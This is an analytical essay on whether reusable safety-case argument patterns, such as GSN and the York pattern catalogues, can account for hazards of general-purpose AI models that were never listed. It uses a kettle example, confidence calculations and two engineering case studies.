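# Can Fixed Argument Patterns Capture Novel Hazards of General-Purpose AI Models?

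## Safety cases, argument patterns and hazards nobody has listed

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies in nuclear power, aviation, rail and defence write them, usually before a major decision such as whether to build or operate a system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: objectives (what counts as safe enough), arguments, evidence, and scope (the conditions under which the argument holds). Reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe.

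Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). They spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on an older practice, in which developers only had to follow set design rules. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now both refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks.

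Engineers often start a safety case from an argument pattern, a reusable structure with blanks to fill in. People can use general-purpose AI models for an open-ended range of tasks. Whether a pattern works for these models depends a good deal on how well the argument covers hazards nobody had listed when the engineers wrote it.

### Hazards, risks and the list

Feakins and colleagues take their definitions from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety terms. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the boiling water or mains voltage in an electric kettle. A hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, such as a child pulling the cord and tipping the kettle over. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity.

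Engineers first try to eliminate a hazard. A kettle has to boil water, so they can only reduce the risk, either by making an accident less likely (a shorter cord) or less severe (a locking lid, so that less water escapes). Someone with the authority to do so must then accept the remaining risk. Engineers record each hazard they have identified, and what they did about it, in a hazard log.

The hazard log can have gaps. The claim that it leaves out nothing that matters, called the completeness claim, is much harder to support than a claim about any single entry. A laboratory can test whether the kettle switches itself off when it boils dry, but no comparable test exists for a hazard that nobody thought to list.

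### Writing the argument down

Safety engineers used to write their arguments as ordinary prose. According to *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (Wei, Kelly and colleagues, 2019), ambiguous wording and cross-references that interrupted the reasoning caused problems, and readers understood the same argument differently. Researchers at the University of York responded in the early 1990s with Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which presents an argument as a diagram.

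The current definition of GSN is in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional body. GSN has six main elements. A goal is a claim. A strategy describes the reasoning that connects a goal to the smaller goals beneath it. A solution refers to a piece of evidence. Context supplies definitions or points to documents such as the hazard log. A justification gives the author's reason for a claim or strategy. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported.

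A five-node argument for the kettle could run as follows:

- Goal G1: The kettle is acceptably safe for household use.
- Strategy S1, beneath G1: Argue over each hazard in the hazard log.
- Assumption A1, attached to S1: The log contains every credible hazard.
- Goal G2, beneath S1: The risk of fire from boiling dry is tolerable.
- Solution Sn1, beneath G2: Test report on the automatic cut-off.

A real argument would have a branch like G2 for every entry in the log. The test report supports G2, and G2 and its sister goals together support G1. But if A1 is false, G1 might be false even when every branch is sound. The SCSC standard uses almost the same sentence as A1 to illustrate the assumption symbol, so this is an ordinary way to write a safety argument. The standard also states that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish that it is true.

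Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) is the other common notation, and several safety case templates for AI use it. *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a description by Adelard, the consultancy that developed the notation, lists only three kinds of node. G1 and G2 would become claims, S1 an argument and Sn1 evidence. A1 would have no symbol of its own. The safety case's author could put it in the text that accompanies a claim or, more demandingly, make it a claim that needs its own support. Wei and colleagues credit GSN with a finer breakdown and with support for modules and patterns, but they originated GSN, so they are hardly neutral.

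Adelard makes the argument node optional where the reasoning is obvious to the intended readers. Feakins and colleagues fault one AI template because a claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument between them. Both notations permit such a link. A better objection is that the step from test results to "no risk" is far from obvious.

### Where patterns came from

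In *Safety Case Construction and Reuse Using Patterns* (1997), Tim Kelly and John McDermid, who worked at York, proposed that engineers document the argument structures they kept reusing. They had noticed that engineers were already copying text from one project's safety case into the next. In a companion paper, *Safety Case Patterns*, they listed six faults of this habit. Four concerned efficiency and consistency. Engineers missed chances to reuse good arguments, managers could not plan around accidental reuse, and nobody recorded the best practice that experienced people knew. Engineers on different projects also argued the same point in needlessly different ways.

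The other two faults are dangerous. An argument that was sound for one system may depend on assumptions that fail for another, and an engineer who copies it may not notice. Because nobody tracks where copied passages go, a faulty argument can also spread through many safety cases.

The remedy came from software design, which had borrowed it from architecture. The architect Christopher Alexander had tried to write down what makes buildings and towns pleasant to live in. In one of his patterns, as Kelly and McDermid retell it, people use a courtyard that has a way through it, something to look at from the seat, and an opening for light and a view, but avoid one with a single entrance and three solid walls. Software designers adopted the idea of patterns in the 1990s and added a documentation format. The best-known version, in the 1995 book *Design Patterns* by Erich Gamma and co-authors, has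 headings for a pattern's intent, the conditions for its use, its consequences and its known uses.

Kelly and McDermid combined this format with GSN. They added placeholders in curly brackets and symbols for repeating a branch n times and for choosing between branches. An engineer instantiates a pattern by replacing its placeholders with the facts of a particular system. Their simplest example argues that {System X} is safe because each safety-related {Function Y} is safe. In a further branch, the engineer must claim either that the functions do not interact or that their interactions are harmless. For the kettle, {Function Y} would become heating, switching off and pouring. After filling in the placeholders, the engineer still has to develop each of those claims with more argument or evidence.

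They insisted that a diagram alone is not a pattern. They expected "ignorant and inappropriate use" if a pattern came without a description of where it applies and, above all, where it does not. They said they wanted to offer guidance and examples for engineers to adapt and had no interest in "hard and fast rules".

Patterns can therefore be called fixed because of how they are used, but not because their inventors forbade changes. A published pattern has a definite set of branches, and an engineer who only fills in its placeholders will get an argument with those branches and no others. How many engineers use patterns this way is a question about practice, which the inventors' stated intentions can't answer. The temptation is real, since there is already a proposal to turn AI safety arguments into standards, to which Feakins and colleagues object.

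### Patterns, templates, sketches and bespoke arguments

A pattern usually covers one part of an argument. A template is a larger blueprint, for a whole safety case or much of one. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, draw the line in this way: their templates lay out how many claims, arguments and pieces of evidence fit together, while their patterns are modular fragments for recurring problems. (The SCSC standard has a narrower meaning for "template argument". There it is a pattern that needs no further development, only a table of data to fill its slots. Nothing else in GSN comes closer to being fixed in the strict sense.)

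A sketch, by contrast, is a best guess at a safety case for one real or imagined system, written to find out what is missing. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, chose sketches for its research on models more advanced than today's because a detailed guess is easier to check for gaps than a high-level scheme. It accepted that a sketch with many guessed details would apply less widely than a template, and it expected to need both.

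Engineers work out the structure of a bespoke argument for one system, but they can still build it from ready-made parts. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for more rigorous safety cases, limits authors to five standard building blocks, on the grounds that wholly free-form argument gives them a bewildering choice. An engineer can assemble those blocks into a unique structure. So pattern and bespoke argument are two ends of a range. When an engineer adapts a pattern heavily, as Kelly and McDermid intended, the result falls somewhere between them. AISI was unsure how much structure AI safety cases should have, and thought that most of the crucial details would depend on scientific debate about experiments regardless.

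### Why general-purpose models strain the method

According to Lee and colleagues, safety cases developed in settings where engineers design a system to a precise specification and search for hazards with established techniques. One such technique, fault tree analysis, works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. After this analysis, the safety argument stays mostly stable until the design changes.

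Much of this is missing for a large AI model. Developers train it on a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and find out afterwards what it can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that new capabilities are often hard to predict, even for developers, and that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict risk in real use. A hazard analysis done before training therefore has to rely on guesses about which abilities will appear.

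The uses are open-ended too. Kelly and McDermid's functional pattern needs a list of every function that affects safety, which is quick to write for a kettle. A single language model may draft letters, write software and answer questions about medicines, and its users keep finding new uses for it. An engineer can normally shorten the list by narrowing the scope of the safety case, but Buhl and colleagues expect frontier AI safety cases usually to cover wide deployment, with many users free to do as they like.

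The system also keeps changing. Manufacturers freeze aircraft software after certification, but Lee and colleagues point out that an AI supplier may update its model without telling the companies that have built products on it. New tools matter as much as new models, because an error can do more harm when the model has access to a company's payment system than when it is only answering questions in a chat window. Buhl and colleagues suggest building in a margin for such changes. Their illustrative safety case allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software, and for some further training, after which the developer must prepare a new safety case.

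Researchers disagree about how far AI safety departs from older safety engineering. Lee and colleagues grant that safety engineers have long dealt with chance, human operators and gradual change in use, but they see something new in where the uncertainty is located and when it arises. Other systems raised similar problems before. Wei and colleagues wrote in 2019 that designers of open adaptive systems, which connect to one another and adjust while running, could hardly anticipate the system's structure, capabilities or surroundings. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and Paterson, 2025) offers a single whole-system approach for both narrow AI and general-purpose models, and keeps established norms such as traceability and attention to context. Feakins and colleagues also expect much of the older toolkit to transfer. But they acknowledge that it is still unclear which hazardous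 events a developer should identify for a frontier model, and the toolkit needs a list of those events as its starting point.

### Three grades of novelty

A novel hazard is one that was absent from the hazard list when the reviewers accepted the argument. This covers very different situations.

The mildest grade is a known type of hazard that arises by a new route. The kettle's hazard log includes fire, but nobody considered that an owner might switch the kettle on from a phone while a tea towel was lying over it. The next grade is a known hazard that the log omits. Other manufacturers have recorded the danger of drinking descaling fluid left in the jug, but this manufacturer's engineers forgot it. The most severe grade is a hazard that nobody has yet described. The people who first worked with X-ray tubes in the 1890s could not have looked up what the rays do to skin.

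The grades need different remedies. A checklist drawn from past experience should catch an omitted hazard, and it may help with a new route if the engineers use it imaginatively, but it cannot contain a hazard that nobody has described.

Whether a hazard counts as new depends on how broadly the list is worded. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page, and a model that reads the text follows them. Lee and colleagues cite it among the behaviours that emerge only under tests resembling real deployment. Engineers could disagree over whether it was an undescribed hazard when it was discovered or a new route to an old one, since attackers had been smuggling commands into databases for years. An entry as broad as "misuse" can make a list look more complete because it covers nearly every later attack, but it gives testers almost no guidance on what to try.

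### Four things "capture" could mean

The claim that a pattern can capture novel hazards can mean several things. It can mean that the pattern has a place for a hazard once somebody finds it, that using the pattern prompts the search that finds the hazard, that the pattern includes measures that limit the harm even if nobody has identified the cause, or that engineers must withdraw the conclusion when the hazard appears. A pattern may do well on one of these and badly on the rest.

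Having a place for a new hazard is the least demanding requirement. If a pattern has a branch for {Hazard X} and permits any number of copies, the engineer adds a copy for the new hazard and argues that the risk is tolerable. This keeps the safety case orderly but doesn't help anyone find the hazard. It works equally well for all three grades only because somebody else has already identified the hazard.

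A pattern must do more to prompt the search for hazards. The branch on interactions in Kelly and McDermid's functional pattern is a modest example, because an engineer cannot complete it without considering whether two individually harmless functions might be dangerous together. *Assurance 2.0* goes further and has authors look for and record defeaters, which are stated reasons why a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence might be wrong. This is meant to counter confirmation bias, the habit of noticing only what supports one's view. Only experiments can show whether such prompts help people find more hazards.

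A safety measure can limit harm even when nobody has identified the cause. A household circuit breaker cuts the current when too much flows, whether the reason is a worn cable, a flooded socket or a fault no electrician has seen before. An AI developer can similarly restrict who has access to a model, what the model can reach, and how much it can do before a person checks. These restrictions may be the only protection available in advance against a hazard nobody has described. But just as a circuit breaker doesn't prevent burns from hot water, they don't prevent harm that occurs through routes they don't control.

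Withdrawing the conclusion means that the engineers stop relying on the claim "acceptably safe" once they learn of a hazard that undermines it. GSN has had symbols for this since the 2021 version of the standard. A critic can attach a counter-claim or contrary evidence to any part of the diagram, and if the challenge succeeds, the author marks that part as defeated. Experts then judge how this affects the claims above it. In one of SCSC's examples, a goal rests on three supporting goals, which could concern the product, the development process and experience in the field. Losing the field evidence weakens the goal, but the experts still accept it.

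*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the *Assurance 2.0* method to AI. Under this method, a safety case is incomplete until its authors have refuted every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. The paper adds that developers need a way to incorporate threats discovered after deployment and to investigate the most significant first.

Suppose someone reports a hazard that is missing from the kettle's log. Assumption A1, that the log contains every credible hazard, is now false, and under SCSC's rules an assumption attached to a strategy applies to the whole argument beneath it. GSN still leaves the response to the engineers' judgement. They could add the hazard, write a new branch for it, declare the log complete again and leave G1 unchanged. They could also conclude that a search which missed this hazard has probably missed others, and take the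 kettle off the market until they have searched again.

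## What published argument patterns assume about the list of hazards

The whole kettle argument depended on assumption A1, that the log contains every credible hazard. Some published patterns make this completeness claim an assumption, while others give it its own branch or leave it out of the diagram. An online catalogue for the NOR-STA software tool has 45 assurance case patterns ("assurance case" is a broader term that includes safety cases). A few influential patterns from the University of York and one from NASA are enough to show these differences.

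### The High-Level pattern

Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, present five patterns that engineers can join into a single argument about the software in a larger system. The one at the top is the High-Level Software Safety Argument Pattern. Suppose a kettle has a small program that controls its heating element. The nodes, from the top down, are:

- Goal: {software Y} is acceptably safe to operate within {system Z}. Context nodes describe the program, the kettle and the conditions of use.
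- Goal: The contribution of {software Y} to the hazards of {system Z} is acceptable.
- Assumption: "All system hazards have been correctly identified."
- Strategy: Argue over each hazard to which {software Y} may contribute, such as fire from boiling dry.
- Goal, one copy per hazard: The software's contributions to {Hazard} are acceptably managed.
- Strategy: Argue over each identified contribution to that hazard.
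- Goal, in support of that strategy: The engineers have completely and correctly identified the ways in which {software Y} may contribute to {Hazard}.
- Goal, one copy per contribution: {software contribution} is acceptably managed. The program might fail to cut the power, for example, or cut it too late.

The completeness claim about the software's contributions is a goal, so engineers must support it with a separate argument, for example about the rigour of the fault tree analysis. Hawkins and Kelly call this goal crucial because it justifies arguing contribution by contribution. One level up, the completeness claim about hazards justifies arguing hazard by hazard, but it is only an assumption.

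Hawkins and Kelly treat the list of hazards as an assumption because identifying hazards is outside the scope of an argument about software. Engineers can identify the hazards of a kettle, for example, only by looking at the whole kettle. Hawkins and Kelly accept the assumption on condition that somebody demonstrates it elsewhere, and they recommend linking to that demonstration if it exists. But in a neighbouring pattern they warn that replacing a supporting goal with an assumption would "significantly reduce the assurance achieved", and that warning seems to apply equally to the list of hazards. The only pitfall they list for the High-Level pattern concerns missed software contributions, and they don't mention missed hazards.

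It may also be that nobody has searched for hazards elsewhere. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) complained that GSN tools did not check whether the conditions attached to one part of an argument held where another part relied on it. A kettle manufacturer is responsible for both the program and the appliance, so it would probably notice if the search had not been done. With a general-purpose model, one company may develop the model and another may build a product on it. The developer doesn't know every system that will use the model, and the product company knows little about the model, so each could reasonably assume that the other had searched for hazards.

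### The ALARP and functional breakdown patterns

Under the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle, engineers keep reducing a tolerable risk until the cost of reducing it further would be disproportionate to the benefit. Kelly and McDermid printed Kelly's ALARP pattern in full as their example of a properly documented pattern.

The pattern's top goal is that the engineers have addressed the system's hazards in accordance with ALARP. Its context is a list of identified hazards and their risk levels, with definitions of "intolerable", "tolerable" and "negligible". The argument has a branch for each level. Engineers must eliminate an intolerable hazard or reduce its risk to a lower level. For a tolerable hazard, they must show that it is unavoidable if the system is to be useful, that they have taken measures against it, and that reducing the risk further would be disproportionately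 expensive. For the remaining hazards, they must show that the risk is negligible.

In the branch on intolerable risks, engineers who never found such a risk can support the goal "No intolerable risks present in system" by citing only the hazard log. Kelly describes the log in an explanatory note as support for a different claim, that no intolerable risks "have (ever) been identified". The log can show that the system has no intolerable risks only if it is complete, and the pattern has no node stating that it is.

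Taken literally, this makes the argument easier to complete when the search for hazards is poor. Engineers could cite an empty hazard log as evidence for the first branch, and would then have no hazards to argue about in the other two. A reviewer would surely object to an empty log, but might easily accept one that lists thirty hazards and omits one.

Kelly lists three pitfalls. The definitions may not cover every level of risk, they may be hard to apply to the information in the hazard list, and the engineers may not agree on when to stop reducing a risk. Kelly does not list a missing hazard as a pitfall. This is consistent with the pattern's stated intent, which is only to argue that engineers have dealt sufficiently with "identified risks". The omission becomes a problem when an author places the finished argument under a goal such as "the kettle is safe", which is not limited to identified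 risks.

Kelly and McDermid's functional breakdown pattern also depends on a complete list, this time of the functions that affect safety. They suggest getting it from a functional hazard analysis (a study of what happens when each function fails). But in the diagram the list appears only as a context node, "Safety Related Functions of {System X}". According to Rushby, people read context nodes in at least three ways. The safety researcher Patrick Graydon recommends reading them as definitions, and Rushby agrees. On that reading, "safety-related functions" just means the functions on the list. A definition can't be false, so the argument doesn't claim that the list is complete. Kelly and McDermid explain that even the branch on interactions covers only those "that have been identified".

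A later pattern from NASA's Ames Research Center ties the argument even more closely to the list. In *Safety Case Patterns: Theory and Applications*, Denney and Pai (2015) turn a hazard table into an argument with one top-level claim for each top-level hazard, and further claims about causes and safety requirements. Their documentation lists the pattern's context as "None specified". They designed it to fit beneath Kelly's older hazard avoidance pattern, in which engineers argue that a system is safe because they have avoided all hazards. When the two patterns are combined, "all hazards" means the hazards in the table. Denney and Pai have also written software that can fill in patterns from tables automatically. This saves tedious work, but software that only copies rows can't detect a hazard missing from the table.

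### Weaver's catalogue and the Hazardous Contribution pattern

Other patterns do better because they require engineers to argue that the list of hazards is complete. *Software Safety Arguments*, by Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, describes an early version of a pattern catalogue that Weaver completed in 2003. Three goals directly support the claim that the system is acceptably safe: the safety requirements are valid, all identified hazards occur at acceptably low rates, and engineers have traced the requirements through every stage of development. To be valid, the requirements must, among other things, cover all the hazards to which the software can contribute. Weaver and colleagues expected engineers to argue for this coverage by showing that their hazard analysis was thorough.

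The structure is more restrictive further down, where every hazardous software failure must belong to one of five types: the software omits something, does something it shouldn't, acts too early, acts too late or produces a wrong value. These types work well for the kettle's program, but nearly every harmful output from a language model would count as a wrong value, whether it was a mistaken drug dose or working instructions for a cyberattack. An engineer could classify almost any new hazard this way without learning anything about it. The pattern also assumes that the system is "of a suitable type", so an engineer with an unusual system has to decide whether the pattern applies at all.

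Hawkins and Kelly later argued that the finished catalogue concentrated too narrowly on known failure modes, and that its rigid structure left little room for the different strategies that novel technologies might need. Kelly had helped to develop the early version, so this was partly self-criticism. Because both of them believe in patterns, their criticism is good evidence that a pattern can be too fixed for new technology. Their replacement has more optional parts. *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* (Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues, 2011) reports two case studies that tried it out.

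The Hazardous Contribution pattern, one of the replacement patterns, is the best example of a pattern that does more than take over an existing list of hazards. Engineers using it look for new hazards at each tier of the design, from the general requirements down to the code. At every tier, they must show that they have correctly identified the hazardous ways the software could fail there and have written safety requirements to deal with them. They must also show that the design at that tier introduces no hazardous errors, by arguing about the design process, the design itself, or both.

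If the kettle's designers let owners control it by phone and run the wireless link on the same processor as the automatic cut-off, a flood of messages could delay the cut-off. Nobody could have found this problem from the general requirements, because it did not exist until the designers chose to share the processor. Engineers who follow the pattern have to look for hazards again when they make a design choice like this.

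This search is limited to hazardous failure modes, which Hawkins and Kelly define as software failures that could contribute to a system-level hazard. The delayed cut-off qualifies because fire is already in the hazard log. The pattern is therefore well suited to finding new routes to listed hazards, but it has no branch for adding a hazard to the log. An engineer might still notice an unlisted hazard and report it. Engineers may also decide that a particular tier doesn't need the search, although Hawkins and Kelly want them to consider how much assurance they lose by skipping it.

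The tiers are also hard to apply to AI because they depend on people designing software by breaking requirements into smaller ones, and nobody designs the inside of a large language model this way. A developer could adapt the idea by treating initial training, later training for particular behaviour, and connection to outside tools as tiers, and searching for hazards again after each one. This would keep the repeated search, which is the pattern's most useful feature, but engineers would have to find hazards by testing a trained model rather than by examining a design.

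### Why "every listed hazard is managed" is not enough

These patterns share a short line of reasoning. Let L be the set of hazards on the list and H the set of hazards the system actually has.

1. Every hazard in L is managed.
2. Every hazard in H is in L.
3. Therefore, every hazard in H is managed.

Line 3 does not follow without line 2. Rushby makes the same point by rewriting an example from the GSN standard as text, with "The only system hazards are H1, H2, and H3" among its assumptions. He keeps the label "assumption" because it is useful to readers, but says that an assumption is logically a premise like any other. He therefore adds a step to support this one, in which the evidence is a description of the hazard analysis and the engineers explain why their method should have found every hazard. He also points out that the original example does not address combinations of hazards. Even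 if the list is complete, two hazards that are harmless enough separately may be dangerous together.

Line 2 is stricter than necessary. The system could be acceptably safe even if Line 3 were false, as long as all the unlisted hazards were too minor to matter or something else kept their effects within acceptable limits.

Some invented numbers show how much the completeness claim can matter. Suppose that a safety case covers five hazards, and the engineers are 99% confident in each claim that a hazard is managed. They are 70% confident that the list is complete. If these judgements are independent, and if any unlisted hazard would defeat the safety claim, then their confidence in that claim should be

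0.99⁵ × 0.7 ≈ 0.95 × 0.7 ≈ 0.67.

This is the probability that the safety claim is true, and it does not mean that the system has a one-in-three chance of causing an accident. Extra work on the five listed hazards that raised confidence in each to 99.9% would increase the total only to 0.70. If the engineers instead improved their search until they were 90% confident in the list, the total would rise to 0.86.

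The assumption of independence matters little here, because the result must lie between 0.65 and 0.70 however the judgements are related. The assumption that any unlisted hazard defeats the claim matters much more. If there were an even chance that the system was acceptably safe despite an incomplete list, the result would be 0.95 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5), or about 0.81. With a 90% chance, it would be about 0.92.

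The more serious problem is that methods for calculating confidence can give implausible results. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve published methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* and found implausible results from nine. Two of the others had no worked example that they could reproduce. One method takes confidence in the completeness of hazard identification as an input. When they reduced this input from 99.9% to 0.1%, the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 90% to 86%. They thought it implausible that anyone who completely distrusted a hazard analysis would still be 86% confident in the system. In the five-hazard calculation, the same change would reduce the result from 95% to about 0.1%, because completeness is a necessary condition there and a high score elsewhere can't make up for it.

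Graydon and Holloway have another objection, which does weaken the five-hazard calculation. How many hazards a system has depends partly on how engineers divide them up. In one method, they started with 21 hazards, with very poor evidence for one of them, and the calculated support for safety was 0.77. When they merged 19 of the hazards into one, without changing the system or the quality of the evidence, the calculated support dropped to 0.08. Multiplying probabilities has a similar defect, so it shouldn't be used to compare safety cases. A team that listed 100 hazards at 99% confidence each would score at most 0.37, even if its list were certain to be complete, while a less thorough team with five hazards at the same confidence and a 70% chance of completeness would score 0.67.

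They also found no trustworthy source for the input figures, and worried that people would trust precise-looking numbers more than they should. Rushby describes himself as more optimistic about probabilistic methods. Whatever the input figures, if any unlisted hazard would defeat the safety claim, nobody can rationally be more confident in the claim than in the completeness of the list.

### Three ways to close the gap

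The most obvious response is to defend the search for hazards. Engineers argue that they chose methods suited to the system, that competent people applied them thoroughly, and that such a search finds practically every hazard that matters. If all three premises hold, the list is practically complete. In *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases*, Gleirscher and Carlan (2017) offer a pattern for part of this argument. They noticed that safety arguments often just cite a large package of analysis, so they wrote the steps of three techniques into the argument itself: fault tree analysis; failure mode and effects analysis, which works forward from a failing part to its consequences; and system-theoretic process analysis, which looks for control actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances.

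In Gleirscher and Carlan's example, a controller operates the doors of a train. The fault tree starts with the train departing with open doors and traces this to a broken position sensor combined with faulty infrared sensors. The argument then links this combination to the decision to fit more robust sensors. A reviewer can follow the reasoning in detail and may well spot a weak step. But the argument covers only the events and failures that the analysts wrote down. Gleirscher and Carlan also leave the adequacy of the evidence out of scope.

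The premise that a thorough search finds practically all hazards is nearly the same as the claim that the list is complete, and evidence about procedure does not establish it. Graydon and Holloway show this with a questionnaire from one of the twelve methods, on whether different people wrote and checked the hazard log, whether their manager is identified, and whether there are attendance records and information on the staff's competence. They imagine two incompetent engineers who work independently and have all the right paperwork, including information that shows their incompetence. The method could still give their hazard log a very high rating. Rates of missed hazards measured in experiments would be better support, provided that the engineers' system resembled the ones in the experiments.

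A different approach limits harm whatever the hazard, as a circuit breaker does. Engineers using this approach argue that serious harm can reach people only through certain channels, that barriers on those channels work even when the cause is unforeseen, and that any harm that gets past them is tolerable. For example, an AI agent whose account has a £100 spending limit cannot lose £1 million of its user's money through that account, whatever the cause. In the numerical example, this approach is what raises 0.67 towards 0.92.

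The Safety Critical Systems Club's catalogue has a few patterns that could help with unlisted hazards. One concerns compliance with defence in depth, a nuclear safety principle. Another, Safety Margin, has "crumple zone" among its tags. A third, Diverse Argument, is meant to avoid dependence on a single line of support. Safety Margin and Diverse Argument are ways to make an argument for some goal more robust, so they help with unlisted hazards only if the goal is about limiting harm and does not name a particular cause.

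Engineers who take this approach list channels instead of hazards. This often helps, since the channels may be fewer and easier to check. For example, a developer can find out which accounts an agent has access to. But a general-purpose model also affects the world through the people who read its answers, and no barrier controls what they do next. Tight limits also remove much of the reason for using a general-purpose model. And an unforeseen hazard could disable the barrier itself.

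Finally, engineers can claim only that the system is acceptably safe while somebody watches for new hazards and acts on them. This requires that monitoring reveals an unlisted hazard before it does intolerable harm, and that someone has the authority and means to intervene in time. This approach fits an older view of safety cases. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid observed that new evidence, new regulations and design changes can challenge a safety case throughout a system's life, and that engineers must assess how each challenge affects the original argument, which many were finding difficult. Some newer patterns include the discovery of hazards in the argument from the start.

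Monitoring fails when the first sign of a hazard is a disaster, or when the harm is too gradual or too scattered for anyone to connect it with the system. It also fails if nobody can withdraw the system, as when a developer has published a model for anyone to download. A safety case that relied on monitoring alone would also partly return to the earliest methods of assurance, which Rushby describes as retrospective. People investigated accidents and then required practices that would prevent a repeat. Engineers in the more innovative industries moved on from these methods because they did nothing to anticipate new kinds of failure.

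These approaches work best together. A spending limit allows time for monitoring to detect problems, and the results of monitoring are evidence of how good the original search for hazards was. The safety argument for a kettle may rest mostly on a careful search. Nobody can list the uses of a general-purpose model, so its safety argument probably has to rely more on monitoring and limits on harm.

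### Patterns compared with bespoke arguments

An argument written from scratch has the same limitation as one that follows a pattern. It can only cover hazards that somebody has thought of, and it needs a claim that the list of hazards is complete, or one of the substitutes above. The comparison between the two therefore depends on the benefits and drawbacks of a fixed structure.

A pattern can prompt engineers to consider whether a list is complete. An engineer who uses the High-Level pattern has to support the claim that the list of software contributions is complete, and may discover that there is little to write. An engineer who starts without a pattern may never raise the question. Rushby also mentions a proposal by Yuan and Kelly to accompany argument schemes with "critical questions" for authors to consider when they fill them in. One of these could be "Who searched for hazards, and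 how?"

Patterns also make safety cases easier to compare and review. If two developers use the same pattern, a regulator can quickly see if one has argued for completeness while the other has assumed it. The pattern also gives reviewers a baseline, so they can ask why an author removed a branch. With a bespoke argument, they must first work out what should be there. Rushby, who criticizes much in both GSN and CAE, thinks community-validated outlines are of "the utmost value" because arguments are hard to write and review.

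An argument that reuses a published pattern inherits the pattern's assumptions. Rushby points out that the conditions for a single step of an argument are much easier to state than those for a large pattern. Even a single step can mislead; for example, an aeroplane is not safe merely because its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe. A larger pattern leaves more of its conditions unstated, and people must judge whether it fits. Rushby thought that complete templates might be sound for showing that software meets its specification, because that task is narrow enough to characterise well. Showing that a general-purpose model is safe is a far broader task.

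The assumptions also come from experience with earlier systems. Kelly and McDermid wanted patterns to capture solutions that had evolved over time, company expertise, tricks of the trade and successful approaches to certification. Rushby warns that safety guidelines built on such experience may not anticipate the novel hazards of new systems, and the warning seems to apply equally to patterns. An approach to certification can also succeed because it persuades regulators, even if it misses some hazards.

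Engineers using a pattern may also attend only to its blanks. Once they have filled in every {Hazard X}, the diagram looks complete even if the list of hazards is not. Someone writing a bespoke argument has to decide what the branches should be, and so has to think about how this particular system could hurt people. In theory, this is the best reason to use a bespoke argument when the hazards are new. But it depends heavily on the writer, who also has blind spots and has no template to compensate for them.

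Much of the weakness in the published patterns does not come from their being fixed. Weaver and colleagues make the completeness of the hazard list a goal, while Hawkins and Kelly make it an assumption, and the two structures are equally reusable. If the publisher of a pattern turned that assumption into a goal with its own branch, everyone who later used the pattern would have to address it, whereas people writing bespoke arguments would each have to remember to include it. But engineers would still have to find convincing support for the goal, and for a general-purpose model a better diagram cannot provide that.

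## Trials and surveys of argument patterns in use

Engineers using the York patterns are supposed to look again for dangerous software failures at each tier of the design. Researchers can learn whether engineers do this, and what they find, only by watching them use the patterns, as Hawkins and colleagues did in their two case studies of 2011.

### A driverless vehicle and an aircraft system

The first system was the Wildcat, an all-terrain vehicle that the defence company BAE Systems had adapted to drive itself off-road. It followed a route marked with GPS coordinates and steered around stationary objects. If it lost the GPS signal, it estimated its position from inertial sensors, which measure its movement, and other onboard sensors. The error in these estimates grows over time, and in a long tunnel it could become large enough for the vehicle to hit an obstacle that its planned path went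 around.

The researchers who wrote the argument had never used the patterns and had limited experience of safety cases. An earlier analysis had identified the hazards for the vehicle and for the drone and ground stations that worked with it, so the researchers did not have to find them. Their argument covered one aspect of one hazard, a collision after the loss of GPS.

The pattern required the team to state how the software could contribute to the hazard, but they had only a safety requirement that a vehicle without GPS should keep to its last good path until the signal returned. This requirement didn't specify what could go wrong, or even whether software or hardware was responsible. The team rewrote it as a failure in which the software does not plan a safe path when the GPS signal is lost or blocked. The change confused them at first, but Hawkins and colleagues consider it a strength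 of the patterns because it is good practice anyway. They also suggest that a more mature product would probably have had a fault tree, which would have isolated the software's contribution without a pattern.

One entry in the team's requirements table comes closer to a novel hazard. The software had to stop the vehicle if GPS was missing for more than 30 seconds, and the team noted that a vehicle stranded this way could fall into enemy hands. The stop was meant to prevent a collision, but it created a different kind of danger. Hawkins and colleagues don't credit the patterns with this discovery, which seems to have come from the team's separate work on requirements.

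The second system was a safety-critical aircraft unit at an early stage of software development. Its developers had already identified hazards and derived safety properties from them, which are conditions the system must meet to count as safe. The software consisted of a Controller, which performed the unit's main functions, and a Safety Monitor. The Controller had to send every critical output to the Safety Monitor as a request, and the Safety Monitor blocked any output that would violate a safety property.

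The patterns require direct evidence at every tier that the software satisfies the safety properties. The developers planned system tests that would provide this evidence at the top tier, but their unit tests at lower tiers would show only that the parts of the Safety Monitor matched their design. If a designer had misread a safety property, the code could pass the unit tests and still be unsafe.

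The patterns also showed that analysis of hazardous failures was missing. The developers had searched the software's overall architecture, in a fairly unstructured way, for new ways it could fail, but they also needed to search at the other levels. This is the best evidence in either study that a pattern can prompt a search, but it is incomplete because Hawkins and colleagues do not report whether anyone then did the analysis or what the results were.

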